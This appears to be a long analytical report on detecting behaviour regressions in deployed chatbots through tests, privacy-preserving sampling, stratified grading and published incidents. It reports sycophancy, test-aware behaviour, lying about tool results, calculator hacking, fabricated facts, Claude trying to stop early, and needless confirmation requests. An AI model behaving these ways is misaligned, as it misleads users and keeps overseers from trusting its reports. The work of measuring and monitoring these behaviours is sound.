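A test can detect a regression only if its questions trigger that regression. Suppose a serving fault spoils 1% of requests. A test with 360 answers would contain three or four spoiled ones, which would lower the score by at most about one point. A fault that appears only in Portuguese, or only after 50 turns, would have no effect on a short test in English.

The score also doesn't show how many users are affected. Test writers choose questions on which the model might go wrong, because questions that almost never produce the behavior reveal little about it. If a model flatters in 40% of answers to such questions and an update raises this to 50%, flattery in ordinary conversations might rise from 5% to 6%, or not at all. Estimating that change requires knowing how often users ask similar questions.

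Models may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions an average of six out of seven for how much they looked like a test. Changes were no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but Kaplan did not study a model that hides a change on purpose. In other research that Kaplan reviews, one team trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, while another found that reasoning models' own mentions of being tested have little effect on their behavior.

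If recognizing tests affected the old and new versions equally, much of the effect would cancel out when they were compared. A new version that is better at recognizing tests is a greater danger, because it could score higher while treating users worse. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI has done, makes the questions look more like ordinary use, but it loses the main convenience of fixed questions, which is that the tester doesn't need access to what users wrote.

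## Sampling private conversations, 2024 to 2026

Fixed questions can't show how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. To find out, a company has to sample its users' conversations, which may include medical histories, legal problems and business secrets. Its promises to users restrict which conversations it can sample and how much its staff can see.

### Which conversations a company examines

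The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues documents its sampling choices in unusual detail. For their main experiments, they analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Temporary Chats (a mode that users can choose for individual conversations) and conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. They also excluded conversations by OpenAI employees and use of its programming tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software calls the models.

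Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis. The team then drew eligible turns uniformly at random.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The samples came from individual subscribers and free users and excluded Team, Enterprise and API traffic, according to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had opted in to having their data used to improve its models, but it mentions no such restriction for ordinary Claude chats. In both cases, the researchers received only group-level results.

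In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues at Google (2026) also analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, without looking at any individual prompt or image.

Access to conversations also depends on the purpose. Anthropic employees do not see raw conversations when they use the company's analysis system, Clio, for research, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. A separate version for safety work lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. Limits on access protect users, but they also slowed Anthropic's investigation of its 2025 serving bugs.

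### How exclusion can hide a regression

Let s be the share of all turns that the company can grade. The overall rate of a behavior is then:

overall rate = s × eligible rate + (1 − s) × excluded rate

The company measures only the eligible rate. Subtracting the overall rate from it gives the bias:

bias = (1 − s) × (eligible rate − excluded rate)

Suppose 60% of turns are eligible, and the model flatters in 5% of eligible turns and 8% of excluded ones. The overall rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 8% = 6.2%, so the measured 5% is 1.2 percentage points too low. Grading more eligible turns would only narrow the margin of error around 5%. If the company knew nothing about the rate in excluded turns, it could conclude only that the overall rate was between 3% and 43%.

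A constant bias would cancel out when the company compared two dates. However, the change in the overall rate also has two parts:

overall change = s × eligible change + (1 − s) × excluded change

If an update makes the model more flattering only when users attach files, the rate of flattery in the excluded traffic might rise from 8% to 10%. The overall rate would rise by 0.8 points, but the measured rate would stay at 5% no matter how many turns the company graded.

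Users can also move between the two groups. Suppose 10% of eligible turns come from people who receive flattery 14% of the time, and the rest from people who receive it 4% of the time, for an average of 5%. If half of the people who receive more flattery opt out of data use, the measured rate falls to about 4.5%, which is enough to hide a half-point regression.

A company can partly fill these gaps by attaching files to the fixed questions described earlier or by sending those questions through the API.

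### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic looks for patterns in conversations that its researchers can't read. The system works like this:

1. Take a random sample of conversations. A small model answers questions about each one, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a facet. The instructions tell the model to leave out names and other identifying details. Software calculates simple facets, such as the number of turns, directly.
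2. Convert each written answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering method then groups the similar ones.
3. Discard clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Have a larger model write a title and a two-sentence summary of each remaining cluster. The model receives 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that it can describe what makes the cluster distinct.
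5. Have a model audit the summaries for privacy on a scale from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. The system removes clusters whose summaries contain private information.

Anthropic tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. The auditing model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the individual summaries, but in none of the cluster summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

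Clio's main advantage for detecting regressions is that it makes its own categories, so nobody has to name the behavior in advance. The tree-based scan used in drug safety needs a predefined category for every outcome. Anthropic used Clio in October 2024 to look for unexpected problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer.

Clio is less suitable for measuring rates. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow even when nothing has changed. The company recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and reading the clusters for detail. It also warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. The question therefore needs an option such as "nothing notable".

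Mistakes in the questions are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Anthropic reports that some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

The minimum cluster size also hides rare behavior. Suppose a behavior occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and assume the minimum is 50 conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 12 examples, so the behavior would have to become four times as common before its cluster was likely to appear. Anthropic's safety version omits the minimum sizes and the privacy audit, which is one reason access to its results is restricted.

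Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of the system could leak private details from synthetic medical chats despite its layers of protection. In a separate audit, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of Anthropic's 2026 pilot and failed. Neither test can establish how much the system might reveal in the worst case, because that requires a mathematical guarantee.

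### Urania and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a system publishes. The system adds random noise, so that its results would be almost as likely with the record as without it. In the formal definition, a system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one record and any set of possible results E:

P(result in E, first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, second data set) + δ

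A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and is zero in the calculations below. At ε = 1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data, the published results can raise that estimate to at most 73%.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with this guarantee, built at Google. *SHIP*, a 2026 paper on a later system, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania adds noise when it locates the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each. A model then chooses up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the top keywords,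 not the conversations, so the guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions.

The noise is costly. Liu and colleagues used a simplified copy of Clio as the standard and measured how many of its topics Urania also found:

| Noise | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Least | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 | 27% |
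| Most | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The ε values of successive steps add up, and counting the cluster sizes added another 1, so even the last row has a total of at least 4. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the least noise to 300 with the most. A model comparing Urania's remaining summaries with the simplified Clio's preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, so the summaries were not necessarily worse. But a company looking for a regression in a narrow topic would probably no longer see the topic.

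Google used Urania in its image study, with a total ε of at most 0.04. It asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting, and published the percentages. These percentages are closer to what a regression check needs than a list of topics is. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that even with 2.1 million conversations, the noise prevented precise comparisons on some measures of language.

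The privacy guarantee in both studies covers each conversation separately, not everything a person has written. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, the effective ε can be 20 times as large. Google's ε of 0.04 can become 0.8, which is still strong protection. An ε of 1 can become 20, which guarantees almost nothing because it allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 485 million. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem for summaries like Urania's. This protection is easier to provide for a simple count.

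### How much noise a count needs

Suppose a company wants to publish the number of flagged turns with ε = 1 for each user. It counts at most 20 turns per user, so adding or removing one person can change the total by at most 20. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a two-sided exponential distribution with a scale of 20/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of:

√2 × 20 / 1 = 28 flagged turns

The privacy noise matters less when the count is large. With 1 million users and 20 turns from each, a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns produces about 2,000 flagged turns. If the turns are independent, chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of 45, and the privacy noise raises it to 53. With 50,000 users, the expected count is 100, and the noise raises the standard deviation from 10 to 30.

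Grading one turn per user reduces the privacy noise to 1.4 flagged turns and also avoids correlated turns. With 1 million users, the company could then expect 100 flagged turns with a standard deviation of 10.1, almost the same as without privacy protection.

Publishing a count every day weakens the privacy guarantee for users who appear in more than one. If the same users appear in 30 daily counts, keeping their total ε at 1 means giving each count an ε of 1/30 and adding 30 times as much noise, or 42 flagged turns a day. The company can avoid this by sampling different users each day, so that each person affects only one count. With 1.2 billion users and a million sampled a day, it wouldn't run out of new users for more than three years.

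In all these cases, the company still holds the exact data. Alternatively, each user's device can add noise before sending anything. Suppose each of 1 million devices grades one reply and reports yes or no. At ε = 1, each device reports the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer otherwise. No single report reveals much, because it could be false.

The company knows how many false answers to expect, so it can subtract them and estimate the true rate. To do so, it divides by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, which also magnifies the random variation. For a rare behavior, the standard deviation of the estimate is:

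√(0.731 × 0.269) / (0.462 × √1,000,000) = 0.00096, or 96 per 100,000

That is almost ten times the rate of a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000. About 269,000 devices would report yes even if the behavior never occurred, and the behavior would add only 46. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 1.4 billion devices before the change and as many after it. Without the noise, it would take 235,000 graded turns per group.

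The method is feasible for common behaviors. Detecting a rise in flattery from 5% to 5.5% would take about 609,000 devices per group, roughly 20 times the usual 31,200 turns. A company whose chatbot runs on its own servers already receives the conversations, so the method makes more sense for models that run on users' phones.

### Stratified sampling for rare behaviors

In a uniform sample, most of the graded turns have nothing wrong with them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its uniform samples can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns appears about 10 times in a uniform sample of 100,000 turns, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

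Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. A cheap program can do the sorting. Tamkin and colleagues describe such a screener in Clio, a small model that answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Anthropic used it to select conversations about US politics before the 2024 election. To estimate a rate for all traffic, a company must also grade some of the turns that the screener did not select, then weight each group by its share of traffic:

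overall rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂

Suppose a screener selects 1% of turns and catches 90% of the behavior. The company has enough money to grade 100,000 turns and divides them as follows:

| Group | Share of traffic | Graded turns | Expected flagged turns | Contribution to the overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected by the screener | 1% | 25,000 | 225 | 9 |
| Everything else | 99% | 75,000 | 0.76 | 1 |

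The weighted estimate is the correct 10 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 3.2 for a uniform sample of the same size. A uniform sample would need about 600,000 graded turns to be as precise. Without the weights, the company would divide 226 flagged turns by 100,000 and get a rate more than 20 times too high.

Grading 75,000 turns from outside the selected group is worthwhile even though it finds at most one or two examples. Each of those examples represents many more turns than an example in the selected group does, so it adds 1.3 per 100,000 to the estimate rather than 0.04. Grading only the selected turns would bring back the exclusion problem, because a new version of the model might misbehave in a way that the screener doesn't recognize.

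Weights also depend on whether the company samples replies or conversations. Suppose 90 of every 100 conversations have 2 replies each, and the other 10 have 50 each. In the short conversations, 5% of replies are flattering, and in the long ones, 10% are. Sampling replies gives a rate of 8.7%, because most replies come from the long conversations. Sampling conversations and grading one reply from each gives 5.5%. Either figure can be useful, but switching between them would look like a large change in the model.

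### Estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious mental distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The user counts assume 800 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Raicu in *About chatbot psychosis*.

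| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures describe what users wrote, not how often the model misbehaved, and they are not diagnoses. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

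OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. If its detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, as high as the whole estimate for psychosis or mania. A stricter detector would make fewer such errors but miss more people in distress. OpenAI expects the estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve, and says future figures may not be directly comparable.

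Because these conversations are rare, it is also hard to detect a regression in how the model handles them. Suppose the model responds badly to 10% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and an update raises this to 15%. Detecting the change takes about 680 such messages per group. If such messages make up 0.01% of traffic, a uniform sample would need 6.8 million messages per group to contain that many, and the rate of these bad responses across all traffic would rise by only 0.5 per 100,000 messages. A good screener would greatly reduce the number of messages to grade, but it couldn't find conversations that the company had excluded. People in distress may be especially likely to choose a Temporary Chat.

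## Four regressions that reached users, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published detailed accounts of two regressions that reached users between April 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders cannot verify everything the companies know about these incidents, but the accounts give enough dates and numbers to work out which kind of check would have caught each fault.

### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

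OpenAI began releasing an update to all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had clearly shown a problem. The company edited the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains the model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

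Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose four changes each raise flattery by one percentage point from a baseline of 5%. With 1,000 graded turns per group, the minimum detectable change is about three points, so each change would probably pass if tested separately, while a test of all four together would probably raise an alert.

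Before the release, results on OpenAI's fixed-question tests looked good, including on most of those about behavior. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

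A larger A/B test would have given the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. If flattery raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 81%, a test with about 24,600 ratings per group would have an 80% chance of finding a significant "improvement". The update had also used the ratings as a training signal, so the A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to increase.

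Counting flattering replies would have taken much less data. OpenAI hasn't published how much flattery rose, but if it doubled from 5% to 10%, about 430 graded turns per group would have been enough to detect the increase.

### Three faults in Claude's serving software, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

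The first regression was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

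The second bug began on August 25. A misconfiguration on one of the three kinds of chip that run Claude occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug affected the step in which the software picks each word from the most probable candidates. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different words as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable word from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed a related symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround, which it removed on August 26, 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. It rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September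 12. The company hasn't published the share of requests that the second and third bugs affected.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics missed all this. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The company opened an incident in the first week of September. In its incident log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

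Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes one of the company's explanations: "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A programming task can still succeed if Claude notices a stray character and corrects it, so a test that scores only the final result would miss the fault. Privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing most conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bugs hard to reproduce.

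Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. A test that bypasses the faulty router can't detect misrouting, however many questions it has.

### How a small share of traffic hides a large fault

Anthropic hasn't published how often misrouted requests failed. Assume that they failed 20 percentage points more often than others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would have risen by:

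0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

This is dilution. The table assumes a normal failure rate of 5% and gives the number of graded turns needed to detect the fault in three ways:

| Comparison | Failure rates | Graded turns per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| All requests, before and after, with 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.16% | 295,000 |
| All requests, before and after, with 16% misrouted | 5% and 8.2% | 940 |
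| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 5% and 25% | 46 |

If a fault affects a share s of the traffic, the overall change is s times the change within that share, and the sample needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/s². For 0.8%, that factor is about 15,600. The table's factor is smaller, about 6,400, because a failure rate of 25% is noisier than one of 5%.

Anthropic serves enough requests to collect 295,000 graded turns, but the result would have been hard to interpret. The shift toward non-work messages described in the first section changed the flattery rate by 0.68 points with no change in the model, more than four times the effect this fault would have had on the failure rate.

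If the router picks servers more or less at random, comparing them over the same period avoids most of that problem, as a holdback group does. A uniform sample of about 5,750 turns would contain 46 misrouted ones. The company only has to record which server produced each turn.

The test also has to check many servers without knowing which is faulty. Testing 100 groups of servers while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% requires raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors. The test then needs about 110 graded turns per group instead of 46, or about 2.4 times as much data. That increase is small compared with the increase caused by dilution.

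A unit test, which checks one piece of code against a known answer, might have caught the third bug without statistics. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn on the apparent lack of such tests. A test could have compared the fast, approximate method of choosing candidate words with the exact one. But it would have had to try many configurations, because the bug appeared only under some of them and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

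### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes, this time in the product's settings and prompts. The first was the lower default for reasoning effort, which lasted from March 4 to April 7. Anthropic had found in internal tests that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and judged this a good trade. It had measured the decline before users complained but misjudged how much they would mind. Anthropic told users how to change the setting back, but most kept the default.

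The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. The new code was supposed to delete it once, when the user returned, but a bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

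This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The bug affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, so comparing resumed sessions before and after March 26 would have avoided the dilution in an average over all sessions. Anthropic might not even have needed a grader, because the bug also stopped requests from reusing text that the servers had already processed. Servers can count these cache misses automatically, and a chart of them for resumed sessions would probably have shown a jump. Anthropic believes the misses are why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

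The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and generally no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

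Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks that evaluation contains. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 67% would take about 3,750 tasks per version if each version attempted a separate random set. If both versions attempted the same tasks and the result changed on 10% of them, about 860 would be enough. A few hundred tasks, run once, would probably have been too few. Collecting more data might have helped as much as choosing a better evaluation.

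Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ notes that users' symptoms differed widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. On April 16, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described complaints across X, GitHub and Reddit. By then, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, and it released the third that same day. The timing of a wave of complaints is therefore a poor guide to when a fault occurred.

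Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that executives first attributed the problems to deliberate changes made to reduce waiting times and token use. Nolan also cites measurements by two outside security companies. TrustedSec said that Claude's code quality had fallen by 47%, based on defects, security issues and task completion. Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The Veracode result is weak evidence of a regression, since detecting a one-point difference at that level takes about 39,000 tasks per model. TrustedSec's figure is far larger than Anthropic's 3%, but the two measure different things, and neither TrustedSec nor Anthropic has published enough detail to reconcile them.

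### What one user's logs could establish

The most detailed outside evidence came from a GitHub complaint that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Claude wrote the accompanying report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

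The analysis counted how many files Claude read for each edit it made and how often the user interrupted it:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Differences this large over so many tool calls are very unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to the February 9 launch of Opus 4.6, which let the model decide how long to reason.

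The user's work had also changed. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Some of the new work may have needed less reading per edit, or more correction, even if the model had not changed.

The report attributes the decline to reduced reasoning and links the decline to an update that hid reasoning from users. According to Cherny, that update changed only the display. The report also estimates the length of hidden reasoning from a signature stored with each block, which correlated at 0.97 with the true length where both were available. The estimated typical length had fallen 67% by late February, before the update hid any reasoning. This early drop fits Cherny's explanation that the model had started setting its own reasoning length,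 and counts against the display change as the original cause.

One of the report's most striking numbers is weak evidence. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was based on the later behavior.

Running the same tasks with the old and new settings would have separated the causes. More logs from the same user would only have made these counts more precise. The report does usefully propose that Anthropic track stop phrases and typed corrections across all users as an early warning. When someone interrupts Claude to type "no, keep going," that shows dissatisfaction even if they never file a complaint.

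Cherny later read five conversations that a user had submitted and reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't responsible. The turns in which Claude had made things up contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five conversations selected by an unhappy user can't establish a rate, but they do suggest grading turns with and without reasoning separately. Anthropic's later account doesn't include this problem among its three causes.

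### Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful regression. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming and did not pursue it further at the time.

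Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided them by the personality that the user had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. All other traffic produced 97.5% of the responses and 33.3% of the mentions. The ratio between their rates is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a non-Nerdy response. This calculation resembles the reporting ratios used in drug safety, except that it compares actual rates.

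The slice led OpenAI to the cause, a reward signal it had used to encourage a playful style when training the personality. In 76.2% of the data sets the company examined, this signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problems without them. The habit also spread beyond the personality. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's own answers later became training examples.

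The Nerdy personality had the highest rate, which revealed where the habit came from. OpenAI retired it in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, and removed the reward signal. The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction against the words to its programming tool Codex.

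A shortage of data can't explain the delay. OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, so this estimate assumes a baseline of 10 per 100,000 responses. Detecting a 175% rise, to 27.5 per 100,000, would take about 96,000 responses per group, which ChatGPT produces in a few seconds. Counting a word also doesn't require a grader.

OpenAI could have searched for the word even without suspecting it, by checking 50,000 words at once. With a 5% chance of any false alarm, this would take about four times as many responses, or roughly 400,000 per group. Deciding which alerts matter is harder. A new model changes the frequency of thousands of words, usually for harmless reasons, and a test doesn't show whether a change reflects an annoying habit or a better explanation. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs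 were legitimate.

### Why users noticed first

User feedback started the investigation in all four cases. A person whose requests keep going to a faulty server sees more failures than the average user. Claude's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but some had many more. Someone who sends 50 requests in a day would normally see two or three failures at a 5% rate, but 12 or 13 if all 50 went to servers with a 25% rate.

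The total number of complaints is still subject to dilution. Suppose a company receives 2,000 complaints on an average day, with a standard deviation of 200, and affected users are ten times as likely to complain. A fault that reaches 0.8% of users adds:

2,000 × 0.008 × 9 = 144 complaints a day

That is less than one standard deviation, so a single day's total would look normal. A cumulative sum chart would need between 10 and 38 days to detect the rise, based on the earlier figures for shifts of 1 and 0.5 standard errors. At 16% of users, the fault would add 2,880 complaints a day, which would be easy to notice. These numbers are assumptions, but the pattern matches Anthropic's account, in which negative reports jumped on August 29, not on August 5.

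The content of complaints can be more useful than their number. One screenshot of Thai characters in an English answer points to a fault that a satisfaction score would not reveal. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. For Claude Code, it credited users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### Whether more data would have helped

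The table compares the eight faults behind the four incidents:

| Fault | Traffic affected | Began | Noticed | Repaired | Checks that missed it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | Rollback from April 28 | Fixed questions, A/B test | Early usage and user feedback |
| Claude misrouting | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | August 5, 2025 | Complaints jumped August 29 | September 4 to 18 | Benchmarks, safety and performance tests | User reports |
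| Claude stray characters | Not published | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | September 2 | Same | User reports |
| Claude word selection | Not published | August 25–26, 2025 | Early September | September 4 to 12 | Same | User reports |
| Claude Code effort | Users on the default setting | March 4, 2026 | Soon after | April 7 | None; tests had shown a slight decline | User feedback |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | March 26, 2026 | Not published | April 10 | Code review, automated tests, staff use | User reports |
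| Claude Code word limits | Sessions using the new prompt | April 16, 2026 | By April 20 | April 20 | Weeks of internal tests | Broader evaluations during the investigation |
| ChatGPT goblins | Two thirds of mentions in 2.5% of responses | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026, in part | Standard evaluations | Complaints and a researcher's request |

Five of the eight support the claim that the companies lacked the right metric or slice rather than enough data. OpenAI needed counts of flattering replies and odd words. Anthropic needed a count of stray characters, a comparison between servers, and a separate look at resumed sessions. In each case, a larger sample of what the company already measured would have helped little.

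The other three fit less well. The word-selection bug needed a direct test of the software. The word limits may have needed more test tasks as well as different ones. Lowering reasoning effort was a problem of judgment, because Anthropic already had the measurement. Judgment also contributed to two of the five that fit, since OpenAI released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts and set the goblin mentions aside after counting them.

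These incidents are a biased sample, because companies can write only about regressions that somebody noticed. Users noticed these because they were large, concentrated in some people's sessions, or strange. A half-point rise in flattery spread evenly over all traffic would be none of those things. Splitting the traffic into slices would not make it stand out, and even with the right metric, a company would need about 31,200 graded turns per group to detect it.

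## Misbehavior rates in ChatGPT traffic, 2025 and 2026

Regressions too small for users to notice can be found only by counting misbehavior. Williams and colleagues published such counts for ChatGPT's "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Their graders looked for 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hateful text, and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, such as lying about what a tool returned. The team also tried to forecast each model's rates by having it answer old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation.

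### Live rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

The rates below are flagged replies per 100,000 turns. The last column divides each change by its standard error, calculated here from the study's approximate sample sizes.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change, in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | +18.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +7.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | +5.9 |
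| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | +5.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | +4.1 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | +2.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | +1.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | −2.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 | −5.5 |

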